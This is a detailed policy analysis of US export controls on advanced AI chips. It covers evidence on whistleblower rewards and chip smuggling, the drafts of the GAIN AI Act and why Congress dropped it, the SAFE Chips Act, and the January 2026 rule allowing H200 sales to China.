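Critics of rewards say that money attracts baseless claims. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) tests this using 5,138 False Claims Act suits that informants filed between 1994 and 2012. Appeals court rulings in 1994, 2002 and 2007 made these suits more rewarding for informants in some regions but not in others, because a federal appeals court's ruling binds only the trial courts in its regional circuit. The 2002 ruling, for example, allowed damages to exceed the amount in the original complaint. The paper compares how the suits changed in the affected regions with how they changed elsewhere.

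Courts in the affected regions received 6.9 percent more suits. The Justice Department, which investigates each suit before deciding whether to join it, spent 36.5 percent longer on the average suit. The share of suits it joined rose by 3.2 percent, and the share that settled rose by 3 percent. If the extra money had mainly attracted baseless claims, these shares should have fallen.

The results do not prove that informants' information got better. The 1994 ruling let informants settle without the department's approval in cases it had not joined, which could have raised the settlement rate by itself. Larger possible damages also give a company more reason to settle. The longer investigations may reflect better evidence, as Dey and colleagues believe, or just bigger cases. The study is better evidence that larger rewards do not cause a flood of bad claims than it is of how much good information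 they bring in.

In the same study, informants who were employees said the company fired them in more than a third of cases and took no revenge in only 21 percent. The study also used public records to compare up to 1,168 informants with colleagues of the same sex, similar age and similar position. The informants' incomes were $5,500 to $6,500 a year lower over the following decade. The expected reward was about $140,000, equal to more than 20 years of the larger loss. The income figures are rough, because they come from the typical income in each person's neighbourhood rather than from pay records.

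*For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, presents research by accounting professor Ronghuo Zheng, who argues that oversized awards can discourage communication inside a company. That can delay the repair of problems or even reduce reports to regulators. Dey and colleagues found no fall in the share of informants who had first told their employer, but they could see only disputes that reached court, so they would miss any problems that employees stopped raising with managers and kept to themselves.

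### Existing rewards that reach some export cases

The Treasury Department pays for reports of money laundering and sanctions evasion. In qualifying cases it must pay informants 10 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, whereas under the informant bill Commerce only "may pay".

Sanctions overlap with export controls but are a separate body of law. They usually forbid dealings with particular people, companies or countries, while the chip rules restrict particular goods. If a broker sold H100s to a Chinese cloud company that is not under sanctions, the sale would break the export rules but not necessarily any sanctions. An employee who reported the sale might still qualify for a Treasury award if the report also showed that the smugglers had laundered the payment.

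The Justice Department runs a pilot programme for reports of corporate crime. It originally covered offences including foreign corruption, bribery of American officials and health care offences, according to *Whistleblowing in Focus* by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. In May 2025 the department added others, including sanctions offences and customs fraud, but not export control violations as such. A chip case could probably qualify only if it also involved one of the listed crimes.

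The other main programmes suit chip smuggling even less well. The False Claims Act rarely applies, because a chip smuggler normally takes no public money. An employee of a listed server maker might be able to report to the SEC if the company had hidden illegal exports from its shareholders. Someone who reports an ordinary case of chips being diverted to an unsanctioned buyer therefore seems unlikely to earn anything under current law, and the informant bill would change that.

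### Whether the results carry over to chip smuggling

None of the studies looked at smuggling, so any conclusion about chips is an inference. The inference is strongest for large American companies such as chip designers, server makers and distributors, the kind of company Berger and Lee studied. These companies have assets the government can reach, staff who do not profit personally from a violation and lawyers who worry about fines. A distributor that feared its own sales staff might report it would probably check a suspicious buyer more carefully.

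Even a good result would leave most of the smuggling in place. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 was 280,000 smuggled chips. If smuggling fell by the same proportion as the F-score, the total would be:

- 280,000 × (1 − 0.12) = about 246,000 chips at the lower end of the effect
- 280,000 × (1 − 0.22) = about 218,000 chips at the upper end

There is no evidence that smuggling would respond this strongly, and there are reasons to expect a smaller response. Many diversions go through small front companies abroad, where everyone who knows about the scheme may share the profits. Employees brought about 70 percent of the False Claims Act cases for which Dey and colleagues had court documents, while customers, the next largest group, brought only 4.5 percent. A chip programme might need more help from outsiders such as freight agents and data centre technicians, and the studies provide little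 evidence of how often such people come forward.

Accomplices could fill part of this gap. The SEC can pay informants who took part in the misconduct, though it may reduce their awards, as it did four times in fiscal year 2025. If Commerce did the same, a member of a smuggling ring would have a financial reason to report the others, provided the government could collect a fine. In one 2025 case, the SEC recognised an informant whose help had saved its staff a great deal of time, but it paid nothing because it had collected nothing.

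When the evidence is in Malaysia or Singapore, an informant is more valuable but the case is harder to finish. The SEC may raise an award when part of the violation took place abroad, because its staff would struggle to find the evidence themselves. A warehouse worker's photographs of server serial numbers could be just as useful to BIS. But BIS would still have to confirm that the servers had been shipped elsewhere, and it would often need help from local authorities with their own priorities. Investigations of False Claims Act suits usually take about two years, even though the Justice Department can demand records from companies in the United States.

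The personal risk could outweigh any reward for people inside China. China was among the five foreign countries that sent the SEC the most tips in fiscal year 2025, so some people there are willing to contact an American regulator. The SEC's report does not give their number or the subjects of their tips, and accounting fraud at a listed company is less sensitive than the supply of chips to China's AI industry. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids people to give data stored in the country to foreign law enforcement without official approval. American informants mostly risk their jobs, and the $140,000 average reward more than covers the usual loss of income. An engineer in Shenzhen might risk prison and would have to receive a large foreign payment without drawing attention. The most likely informants from China are probably people who have already left.

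The last difficulty is staffing. If Commerce received a tenth as many tips as the SEC did in 2026, it would get 2,600 a year, or about nine for each of BIS's 299 enforcement positions. Each tip would need a decision within 60 days. Two people as persistent as the SEC's most frequent correspondents could add 12,000 tips, or 40 for each position. With the 669 positions the administration requested for 2027, the 2,600 tips would come to about four each.

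False Claims Act informants ease this burden in ways that the bill's informants would not. They have to file a complaint in court, usually through a lawyer who has little reason to take a hopeless case, so weak claims are often never filed. Under the bill, anyone could send a report through Commerce's online portal for free. The finding that larger rewards did not bring a flood of bad lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that the portal would avoid a flood of bad reports. False Claims Act informants can also pursue a case alone if the Justice Department declines to join, as it does in about three quarters of cases.

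## The GAIN AI Act and priority for American buyers (2025)

The Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, would have changed the export rules, while the informant bill would make the existing ones harder to break. Before a chipmaker could get a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China, it would have had to offer the same chips to American buyers and certify that no American customer was waiting for them. Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, led the effort. The Senate passed a version in its annual defence bill on 9 October 2025, but the final bill that December did not include it.

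Members of Congress wrote several texts under the same title, and much of the disagreement about the bill comes from mixing them up. Banks and Warren submitted theirs as an amendment on 2 September, and the Congressional Record printed it as *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). On the same day, John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House China committee, had a House *GAIN AI Act of 2025* ready with nearly the same wording. Two standalone bills followed the Senate vote. Moolenaar introduced a revised *GAIN AI Act of 2025* on 31 October as H.R. 5885, according to Digital Policy Alert's *GAIN AI Act of 2025 (HR5885) introduced to House of Representatives*. Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced the Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, S. 3150, on 6 November.

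### Which chips the bill covered

The September draft covered any chip that met at least one of these tests:

- a TPP of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 3.2 or more
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, interconnect bandwidth (the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips) of 1,100 or more, or a sum of the two of 1,700 or more

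The bandwidth test mattered most because it covered the H20, the main chip Nvidia had been selling to China. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, so it falls just outside the tests based on those measures. But its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the threshold.

The draft also included a non-binding statement of policy that Commerce should refuse licences for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, such as the H100, and restrict weaker chips while Americans were waiting for them. The binding clauses did not distinguish between these two groups of chips, so an exporter of H100s could have submitted the same certificate as an exporter of H20s, and BIS could then have approved the sale. The standalone bills dropped the policy statement.

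They also excluded chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres. The September draft had no such exclusion, so it would also have covered the most powerful gaming cards.

### Which sales needed a certificate

Accounts at the time disagreed about whether Americans would get priority over every foreign buyer or only over buyers in hostile countries. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators want Nvidia to give American buyers first option* described the September draft as covering all foreign customers, including those in allied countries. MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, written for Americans for Responsible Innovation, also described priority over sales "abroad". But when the Senate passed its version, Taipei Times (2025) reported that American companies would get access before China.

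The September text shows how both readings arose, because it contained two requirements with different reach. BIS would have had to require a licence for nearly every export of a covered chip, except to countries in three groups that the export rules treat favourably, which include Japan and most of Europe. The seller needed a certificate only if the chips were going to one of two kinds of country:

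- a country under a comprehensive American arms embargo, such as China
- a "country of concern", which meant one that hosts, or intends to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an embargoed country, in the assessment of the Director of National Intelligence

A sale to Germany would have needed neither a licence under this draft nor a certificate, so the draft did not put American buyers ahead of buyers in Germany or Japan. A sale to Malaysia would have needed a licence, but no certificate unless the intelligence director had placed Malaysia in the second group. A sale to a country like China would have needed both.

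The broad licence requirement might have done more against smuggling than the certificate, because BIS would have seen the buyer's name before chips left for a country like Malaysia, where diversion often starts. BIS would also have had many more applications to review, and this draft included no money for the work.

Descriptions of the version that the Senate passed differ on whether the certificate was required for exports to all countries or only to countries of concern. *"America First" for AI Chips*, from the law firm Baker Botts, describes the certificate as a condition of licences to export advanced chips and mentions no limit on the destination. Banks, however, said that the measure would curb exports to China and other foreign adversaries, and *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, described priority over "countries of concern". The narrower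 reading is more likely, because the draft before the vote limited the certificate to adversaries and the countries hosting their facilities, and the bills after the vote limited it to countries of concern. A short legal summary could omit that limit, whereas the sponsors had no obvious reason to extend the certificate to allies for one month and then withdraw it.

The standalone bills replaced the September definition of a country of concern with a list of the countries in two restricted groups under the export rules, plus Hong Kong and Macau. *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (Brookings, 2025) counts about two dozen. The bills covered chips going to those countries and chips bought by any company that was based in one or whose ultimate parent was. They would have covered a Chinese company's own data centre in Malaysia, which the September certificate would probably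 have missed. None of the texts would have stopped a Chinese developer from renting time on chips that a Malaysian company owned.

### What the exporter had to certify

Under the September draft, the applicant had to certify that it met four conditions:

1. **First refusal.** On deciding to sell, the applicant had notified Americans of the planned sale, including the price and quantity. It had waited at least 15 business days and given preference to any American who asked to buy some or all of the chips on the same terms.
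2. **No backlog.** It had no current backlog of American requests for the chip or a comparable one.
3. **No foreseeable harm.** It could not foresee that the export would create such a backlog or reduce the production capacity available for American customers.
4. **No better terms abroad.** It was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than Americans.

BIS would have had to deny any licence application without the certificate. It could still have refused an application on security grounds even if the certificate was complete.

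The certificate was the seller's own statement, so its value depended on how BIS checked it. The draft gave BIS 90 days to write rules on record-keeping, penalties for false statements and ways of measuring a backlog. It also required BIS to build an online portal where sellers would post planned sales and Americans could respond.

The September draft did not define a backlog, although this was the condition most likely to stop a sale. A chipmaker with a full order book nearly always has an unfilled American order. Under a literal reading, one such order might have blocked every sale of that chip to China, even if the American customer did not expect delivery for months. The word "comparable" broadened the condition, since orders for a newer chip might also have blocked sales of an older one.

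S. 3150 defined its terms more precisely. An order counted as part of a backlog only if an American had made a documented request, specifying quantity, price and delivery time, that the seller had not filled or could not fill within commercially standard lead times. This definition may have been too generous to sellers. If customers normally wait 12 months for a new chip, the seller could argue that 12 months is the standard lead time and that it has no backlog. The bill also tied "comparable" to chips that use substantially similar production processes, infrastructure or supply, so a shortage of one Nvidia chip could probably still have counted against exports of another if both needed the same scarce factory capacity.

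### One order through the certificate

Suppose the September draft is law and Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H20s to a Chinese cloud company at $12,000 each, or $120 million in all.

Nvidia posts the quantity and price on the portal and waits three weeks. A university asks for 500 chips, a start-up 1,500 and an American cloud company 4,000. Nvidia has to give them preference, which leaves 4,000 of the 10,000 chips for the Chinese buyer. The Americans pay 6,000 × $12,000 = $72 million, so Nvidia has lost no revenue so far. The remaining 4,000 chips would bring in another $48 million.

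Nvidia then checks its order book. If another American customer is waiting for H20s, or for a chip that BIS considers comparable, Nvidia cannot truthfully certify that it has no backlog, and BIS has to deny the licence for all 4,000 chips. If nobody is waiting, Nvidia still has to consider production capacity. Chips already in a warehouse would easily meet this requirement, but chips that TSMC has yet to make might use capacity that American orders will soon need.

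If American customers have been paying $13,000 for the same chip, offering it to the Chinese buyer for $12,000 fails the price test. Nvidia would have to charge the Chinese buyer more or the Americans less before it could submit a complete certificate. BIS would then review the application under whatever licensing standard is in force, and it could still refuse.

Under S. 3150, the order could take about six weeks. American buyers would have 15 business days to request chips and another 15 to take "material steps" towards completing the purchase. If the start-up could not raise the money, its 1,500 chips would become available for export again. The Chinese buyer could then receive 5,500 chips, worth $66 million, if Nvidia met the other conditions.

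American buyers would probably have made little use of first refusal on the H20, because they could lawfully buy much stronger chips. Even if none of them wanted an H20, demand for those stronger chips could have blocked H20 exports to China under the bill's condition on backlogs. In a persistent shortage, the bill would have worked much like a ban on sales to China.

The process also offered less to small buyers than its sponsors suggested. The September draft would have let several small requests combine to match the full quantity for sale. S. 3150 did not allow this, and it barred officials from choosing among American buyers, so if the cloud company and the university wanted the same chips, the seller could choose the cloud company.

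### What changed between September and November

Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) gives the Senate vote as 77 to 20. Senators were voting on the whole defence bill, so the result is weak evidence of support for the chip provision.

According to Baker Botts, the passed version had a condition that appears in neither the September draft nor the November bill. The exporter would have had to certify that foreign entities would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside those entities' home markets. In the example, the Chinese cloud company could have served customers in China but could not have competed with an American cloud company for customers in Indonesia. Nvidia would have had to vouch for years of conduct it could not observe, so a cautious lawyer might have advised against signing.

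S. 3150 instead offered American companies something in return. Smith (2025), in *Senate Bipartisan Bill Proposes US Access to Advanced AI Chips*, reported on the November bill, which would have created a category of "trusted United States persons". Such a company could have sent chips without the usual licence to a country that was not a country of concern, provided that it kept ownership and control of them once they were running. To qualify, it would have had to meet these main conditions:

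- security measures against diversion
- no more than 10 percent ownership by entities based in countries of concern
- no majority of its computing power, measured in TPP, outside the United States
- annual audits or attestations

A cloud company with the equivalent of one million H100s could therefore have placed up to half a million of them abroad. The exemption would have helped companies such as Microsoft, which operate data centres in many countries, and given them a reason to back the bill. The security conditions resemble the checks in a tracking mandate, but the exemption would have covered only chips that the trusted company kept, so it would not have helped BIS follow chips that a server maker sold to a reseller.

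| | September draft | Version passed on 9 October | S. 3150, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales that need a certificate | To embargoed countries and hosts of their military or intelligence facilities | Accounts differ; probably only to adversaries | To companies based in listed countries, or with parents there |
| First refusal | 15 business days, with price and quantity published | Yes | 15 business days, with no duty to publish confidential terms |
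| Backlog | Undefined | No current or foreseeable backlog | Documented orders that the seller cannot fill in standard lead times |
| Limit on the buyer's competition abroad | No | Yes | No |
| Exemption for trusted US companies | No | None in Baker Botts's summary | Yes |

### Whether exports delayed American customers

The September draft asserted that Americans were waiting "many months, if not longer" for the latest chips because sales to adversaries were taking up production capacity. This combines the claim that American buyers had to wait with the claim that exports made them wait longer.

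There is good evidence for the wait. Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that in late 2024 customers had booked Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest, about 12 months ahead. It also quoted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, telling investors in 2025 that "everything's sold out". Huang had an incentive to present demand as strong, but the long order book for Nvidia's best products is hard to dispute.

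These figures do not show that exports caused the wait, and other figures help only a little. The H20s that China had imported by April 2025 equalled about 220,000 H100s in computing power, but their effect on factory capacity could have been larger than this suggests. The H20's silicon die is about as big as the H100's, but the chip has only about 15 percent of its TPP (2,370 ÷ 15,800). The number of H20s was therefore roughly:

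220,000 ÷ 0.15 = about 1.5 million chips

If silicon was the main bottleneck, TSMC could have used the same capacity to make a similar number of full-strength processors. That would be a large loss to American buyers, but it is an upper limit, since finished chips also need memory, advanced packaging and buyers with somewhere to install them, and American customers increasingly wanted newer designs. The estimate is most relevant to 2024 and early 2025. Commerce's licence requirement effectively halted legal H20 exports from April to July 2025, and Huang still described the market as sold out afterwards. The halt evidently did not end the shortage, though it might have eased it.

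Opponents replied that American buyers lacked electricity more than chips. Brookings quotes two executives speaking to investors in late October 2025. Andrew Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that "maybe the bottleneck is power" and that it might at some point move to chips. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said that for several years her company had been short of space or power rather than processors themselves. Her remark is awkward for supporters because Microsoft backed the bill. If Microsoft had no room for more chips, extra ones diverted from China might have gone unused.

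However, the remarks describe two of the world's largest buyers, while the bill's stated beneficiaries were start-ups, small businesses and universities. A company that orders billions of dollars' worth of chips can get priority that a university cannot. Small buyers can also rent computing capacity from the large cloud companies, so limits on power affect them too. Comparing requested and actual delivery dates for customers of different sizes, before and after the H20 restrictions, would come closer to settling the matter, but neither side's public figures include this comparison.

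American buyers probably waited for Nvidia's best chips, and H20 production may well have lengthened the wait in 2024. There is much weaker evidence that exports to China were still making American customers wait in the autumn of 2025, when the Senate voted.

### Arguments for and against the bill

Warren said that small businesses and start-ups should not have to wait in line behind China's technology giants. Banks said the bill would make American industry more competitive and restrict exports to adversaries. Americans for Responsible Innovation made the same two arguments, and in September it joined American Compass, a conservative economic policy group, in urging the Senate to keep the provision. Supporters answered complaints about lost sales by arguing that, if chips are scarce, a chipmaker that loses a Chinese order can sell to another buyer.

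The two arguments support the same rule only while the shortage lasts. If the problem is that advanced chips help China's military or its AI companies, the chips will be just as dangerous once American customers have all they want, yet exporters could then easily provide the certificate. A performance limit, like those in the later bills on China sales, does not depend on market conditions. The September draft seems to address this with a policy statement against licences for the strongest chips, but the statement had no legal force.

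Nvidia denied that it deprived American customers to serve foreign ones. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's main trade group, also opposed the bill, and Taipei Times reported complaints from technology leaders and industry groups that it would restrict competition and weaken innovation. In September David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, urged Republican senators to drop the provision, according to Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). The administration wanted American chips to spread around the world and worried that the bill would conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China. Sacks also warned that China was rapidly reducing its reliance on American chips and that Huawei would gain if American companies could not sell more widely.

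Part of this objection applies only to a broader bill than the one the sponsors wrote. The certificate probably did not apply to sales to allies, and S. 3150 would have made it easier for trusted American companies to build data centres abroad. The objection is stronger for sales to China. A Chinese developer that uses Nvidia's chips also learns Nvidia's software, and Nvidia would lose that foothold even if an American bought the same chips at the same price. The value of that foothold depends on how fast China would have switched to its own chips anyway. If Sacks was right that China was already switching quickly, continued sales would have preserved less influence than he hoped, while still supplying Chinese companies with computing power.

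The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argued in *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* that the bill revives key features of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration had rescinded over its expected harm to American chipmakers. The comparison partly fits the September draft, which would have required licences for much of the world. It fits the standalone bills less well, because they focused on companies from countries of concern and, unlike the framework, did not cap how many chips other countries could buy.

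Brookings, another Washington think tank, made the most detailed argument about the market. It argued that a foreign buyer who knows an American can take over the deal at the last minute has less reason to negotiate seriously, so the right of first refusal should push prices down. Public notices would also show non-American competitors what Nvidia was about to sell. These concerns fit the September draft, which would have made prices and quantities public. Under S. 3150, exporters would not have had to reveal customers, contract terms, delivery schedules or prices, so competitors would have learned much less. But an American start-up can hardly exercise a right of first refusal without learning the price, so it would presumably have had to ask the seller privately.

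Brookings also objected that a seller might make an honest forecast and still face accusations if a shortage appeared later. AI chips depend on outside factories, and a delay there could create a backlog that the chipmaker did not cause. S. 3150 limited the forecast to 12 months and to material information the seller knew. But it left BIS to write the guidance on when an export creates a backlog, so the seller's legal risk would still have depended heavily on officials' choices.

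The Brookings case has an internal tension, though. If power was the real constraint and American buyers had enough chips, few would have used their right of first refusal, and most sellers could have certified that there was no backlog. The bill would then have added only a few weeks and some paperwork to each sale. It would have seriously damaged sales in China mainly if chips were scarce, as its supporters claimed. The exception is an American company that orders chips before it can install them, because its unfilled order might still count as a backlog and block a sale to China.

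### Why the final defence bill left it out

Akin reported on 26 September that the provision was already in the manager's amendment of Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. It therefore reached the Senate's text despite White House opposition. In the House, Moolenaar and his Democratic counterpart Raja Krishnamoorthi offered a similar proposal, but it never got a floor vote. Baker Botts noted after the Senate vote that the decision was now up to negotiators from the two chambers.

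The sponsors gathered support over the next weeks. The cosponsors of S. 3150 included Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Tom Cotton, a prominent Republican on national security. The changes to the bill also addressed some of the objections, especially those about gaming chips, confidential prices and the meaning of a backlog.

In early December, Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) cited two people familiar with the negotiations who said the final text would probably leave the provision out. They expected the text to contain a separate limit on American investment in Chinese technology, so negotiators were evidently willing to include some measures against China.

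The GAIN AI Act was most likely left out because the President's adviser and the leading chipmaker firmly opposed it and the House bill had no version of it. Senate negotiators would have had to persuade the House to accept a provision its members had never voted on. Leaving it out also required no public vote against priority for American customers, a vote that would have been hard to defend. The dispute over the shortage may have made the decision easier, but the reporting does not show that it was decisive.

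BIS included some conditions on priority for American buyers in its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China. The standalone bills, like the informant bill, will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

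## The H200 decision and the SAFE Chips Act (December 2025 to January 2026)

Senators Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced the Secure and Feasible Exports of Chips Act, or SAFE Chips Act, on 4 December 2025, the week that negotiators were dropping the GAIN AI Act from the defence bill. It went to the Banking Committee, according to the U.S. Senate's *S. 3374* (2025). The bill would have made Commerce refuse licences to sell China any data centre chip much stronger than the H20, whether or not US buyers were waiting for it. Four days later President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a sale the bill would have barred.

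### Which sales the bill would have barred

The U.S. Senate's *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* (2025) would add a new section, 1758A, to the Export Control Reform Act. It covers any chip that BIS already lists in its control categories for advanced AI chips, and any chip "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to one of those. It also covers a chip that meets at least one of these tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
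- a TPP of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of 3.2 or more
- memory bandwidth of 4,100 gigabytes per second or more
- interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 gigabytes per second or more
- memory and interconnect bandwidth that add up to 5,000 or more

Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres are exempt.

The sponsors set the memory bandwidth limit at 4,100 GB/s so that the H20, at about 4,000, would fall under it. The GAIN AI Act's much lower limit would have covered the H20. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same processing power, which is more than three times the bill's processing limit.

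The H20's TPP is only about 1 percent below the threshold in the second test, so a Commerce Secretary who wanted to stop H20 sales could have argued that the chip was "substantially similar" to one above the threshold.

The restricted countries are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the bill names Hong Kong and Macau. It covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and sales anywhere to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those countries. Like the November version of the GAIN AI Act, it would still let a Chinese company rent time on chips owned by a Malaysian company.

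The bill contains no waiver. Read literally, it would stop Microsoft from installing an H200 in its own data centre in Shanghai. It also contains no clause cancelling licences BIS has already issued, so a buyer that had a licence before the bill became law could probably still have received its chips.

### What would have lasted 30 months

*Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025) describes a duty to deny licences for at least 30 months, and news reports repeated this. In the bill's text, however, the duty to deny has no end date. For the first 30 months, the Secretary could not change the technical parameters that define a covered chip.

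After that, the Secretary could raise or lower the thresholds by publishing a notice, subject to two conditions. A majority of the End-User Review Committee would have to approve. This is the group of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury that decides who goes on the Entity List. The Secretary would also have to brief the Senate Banking Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee at least 30 days before publication. The briefing would have to cover:

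- what the change is, and when Commerce expects to publish it
- why it is in the national interest
- how the resulting sales would affect China's leading AI companies and its military and cyber capabilities
- how far the United States would keep its lead in computing power

Congress would not have voted on the change and could have stopped it only by passing a new law, for which 30 days is very little time. The bill would therefore have been strict for two and a half years and fairly permissive afterwards. If Trump had signed it on 1 January 2026, the freeze would have ended on 1 July 2028, less than seven months before the end of his term. If nobody had acted then, the old thresholds would have stayed in force, which would have helped those who want limits. An administration that wanted to sell would have had to persuade other departments and explain itself to Congress, as well as loosen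 the rule, which is all that ordinary export rules require.

### How Trump's decision changed the "current limits"

The sponsors presented the bill as support for the President. Ricketts said it would codify Trump's "current AI chip limitations", and Tom Cotton, a cosponsor, said much the same. This was a slight overstatement even on 4 December, because BIS then presumed it would refuse licences for chips like the H200 but could still grant one, and the bill would have removed that choice. The sponsors also had a reason to hurry, since the administration was already considering H200 sales, as the Jerusalem Post noted when it reported the bill's introduction.

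On 8 December Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, but not its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips, to "approved customers" in China (Fortune, 2025). He said the government would take a 25 percent fee, up from the 15 percent proposed in August, and that AMD and Intel would get the same treatment, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. He did not say how many chips could be sold. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the H200 was almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to a Reuters report carried by WDEZ. Measured only by total processing performance (TPP), it is about 6.7 times as powerful.

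The bill's requirements were the same as on 4 December, because its thresholds are fixed numbers that do not depend on what Commerce allows. But senators who had offered to write the President's policy into law were now asking Congress to overturn it, which would require either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. Four more senators, including Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren, still joined the original six sponsors, but BillTrack50 recorded no committee action by February 2026. By then the House had moved to the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress review sales of chips like the H200 and ban stronger ones outright.

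### The January rule: which chips, and how many

BIS put the decision into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule moved chips that meet its conditions from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. BIS expected this to add about 100 licence applications a year.

The performance limits are a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A chip must satisfy both.

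| | H20 | H200 | SAFE Chips Act would bar | January rule allows review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | about 2,370 | about 15,800 | 4,800 or more, or less if the chip is dense | below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | about 4,000 | about 4,800 | 4,100 or more | below 6,500 |

These limits alone would let a chipmaker design a new product for China that falls just below them, as Nvidia did with the H800 and the H20. The rule's summary excludes such products by covering only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The binding text omits that condition, but its volume cap is nearly as effective against a chip made only for China.

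Under the cap, the combined total processing performance (TPP) of a given chip exported to China and Macau may not exceed half the combined TPP of the same chip shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from its launch to the date of the application. A chip with no US sales has a quota of zero. The rule's introduction states the cap in units shipped instead of TPP, but the result is the same because every unit of a given chip has the same TPP. If Nvidia has shipped one million H200s to US customers for domestic use, it may ship up to 500,000 to China and Macau. Because the cap is based on lifetime shipments, the quota for an older chip stops growing when US customers stop buying it.

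The easier review applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from other countries, transfers within China, and sales to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. As a result, Alibaba could obtain H200s more easily for a data centre in Hangzhou than for one in Kuala Lumpur, even though the second would be easier for American officials to inspect.

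### The checks on buyers

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or intelligence users, for weapons programmes, or for companies on the Entity List, and that none of these will have remote access. The buyer must describe how it screens its own customers. The exporter must also give BIS a list of the intended cloud customers from China, Macau, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

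A buyer that rents out computing time may not pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) to anyone the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. It also may not give barred users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. The exporter must also describe the physical security at the site. The rule sets no minimum standard for the screening or the security, so a lot depends on how critically BIS reads the descriptions.

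CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) argues that most of these checks cannot be enforced. Once chips are in China, a buyer can move them to another company, and Chinese law obliges private firms to help the military and the security services. A cloud company such as Alibaba would have to report its customers to a foreign government even against Beijing's wishes. CNAS also cites a Georgetown University study in which nearly three quarters of the organisations that won several AI contracts from China's military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. A promise of no military use from such firms is therefore hard to rely on.

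Washington licensed sales to Tencent even though, as Khawam points out, the Defense Department lists it as a "Chinese Military Company". That list is separate from the export rules' definition of a military user, so the licence did not necessarily break the rule. Chris McGuire, of the Council on Foreign Relations, concluded that no rule could permit such sales while protecting national security, and that the only sensible policy was to sell China no AI chips.

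### Supply for American buyers

Under the rule, the exporter must also show that filling the Chinese order would not delay any existing or new American order for any of its advanced chips, allowing for normal lead times. It must certify that the order will not use factory capacity anywhere in the world that would otherwise make similar or better chips for Americans.

The rule's certification condition is close to the GAIN AI Act's no-backlog condition, and BIS arguably adopted the bill's central principle a few weeks after the bill failed. The rule is tougher in some ways, because the bill would have compared the exported chip only with "comparable" ones and had no cap on volume. But the rule omits the right of first refusal, the part of the bill that would have given a start-up or a university a chance to buy the chips. An exporter without the certificate faces a presumption of denial, whereas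 the bill would have made denial mandatory. BIS can also remove the condition by publishing another rule.

CNAS doubted that any exporter could honestly sign. The H200 needs the same TSMC production process and packaging as the better Blackwell chips. TSMC's chief executive had described capacity for advanced chips as about three times short of demand, and SK Hynix, which makes roughly 60 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory, had sold its entire output for 2026. Selling chips already made would take no capacity from anyone, and Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in January 2026, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, a post on an online forum. New production is much harder to justify.

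BIS granted licences, so it could regard the condition as met, even though the condition looks like a near-ban during a shortage. Nvidia disclosed the first approval on 25 February, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Meeks Statement on Trump Administration’s Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales*. This matters for the GAIN AI Act too, because BIS would also have judged its certificates.

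### Testing and the 25 percent payment

Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application claims. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial interest in the sale. It may test a sample from each batch. In its announcement, BIS said the testing would verify "performance and security", but the rule requires the laboratory to check only computing power, bandwidth and memory.

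The rule does not mention a payment. Trump imposed the payment separately on 14 January in *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), a proclamation that puts a 25 percent tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. The proclamation exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, repairs, consumer products and public bodies, among other uses, but not chips that only pass through the country on their way to China.

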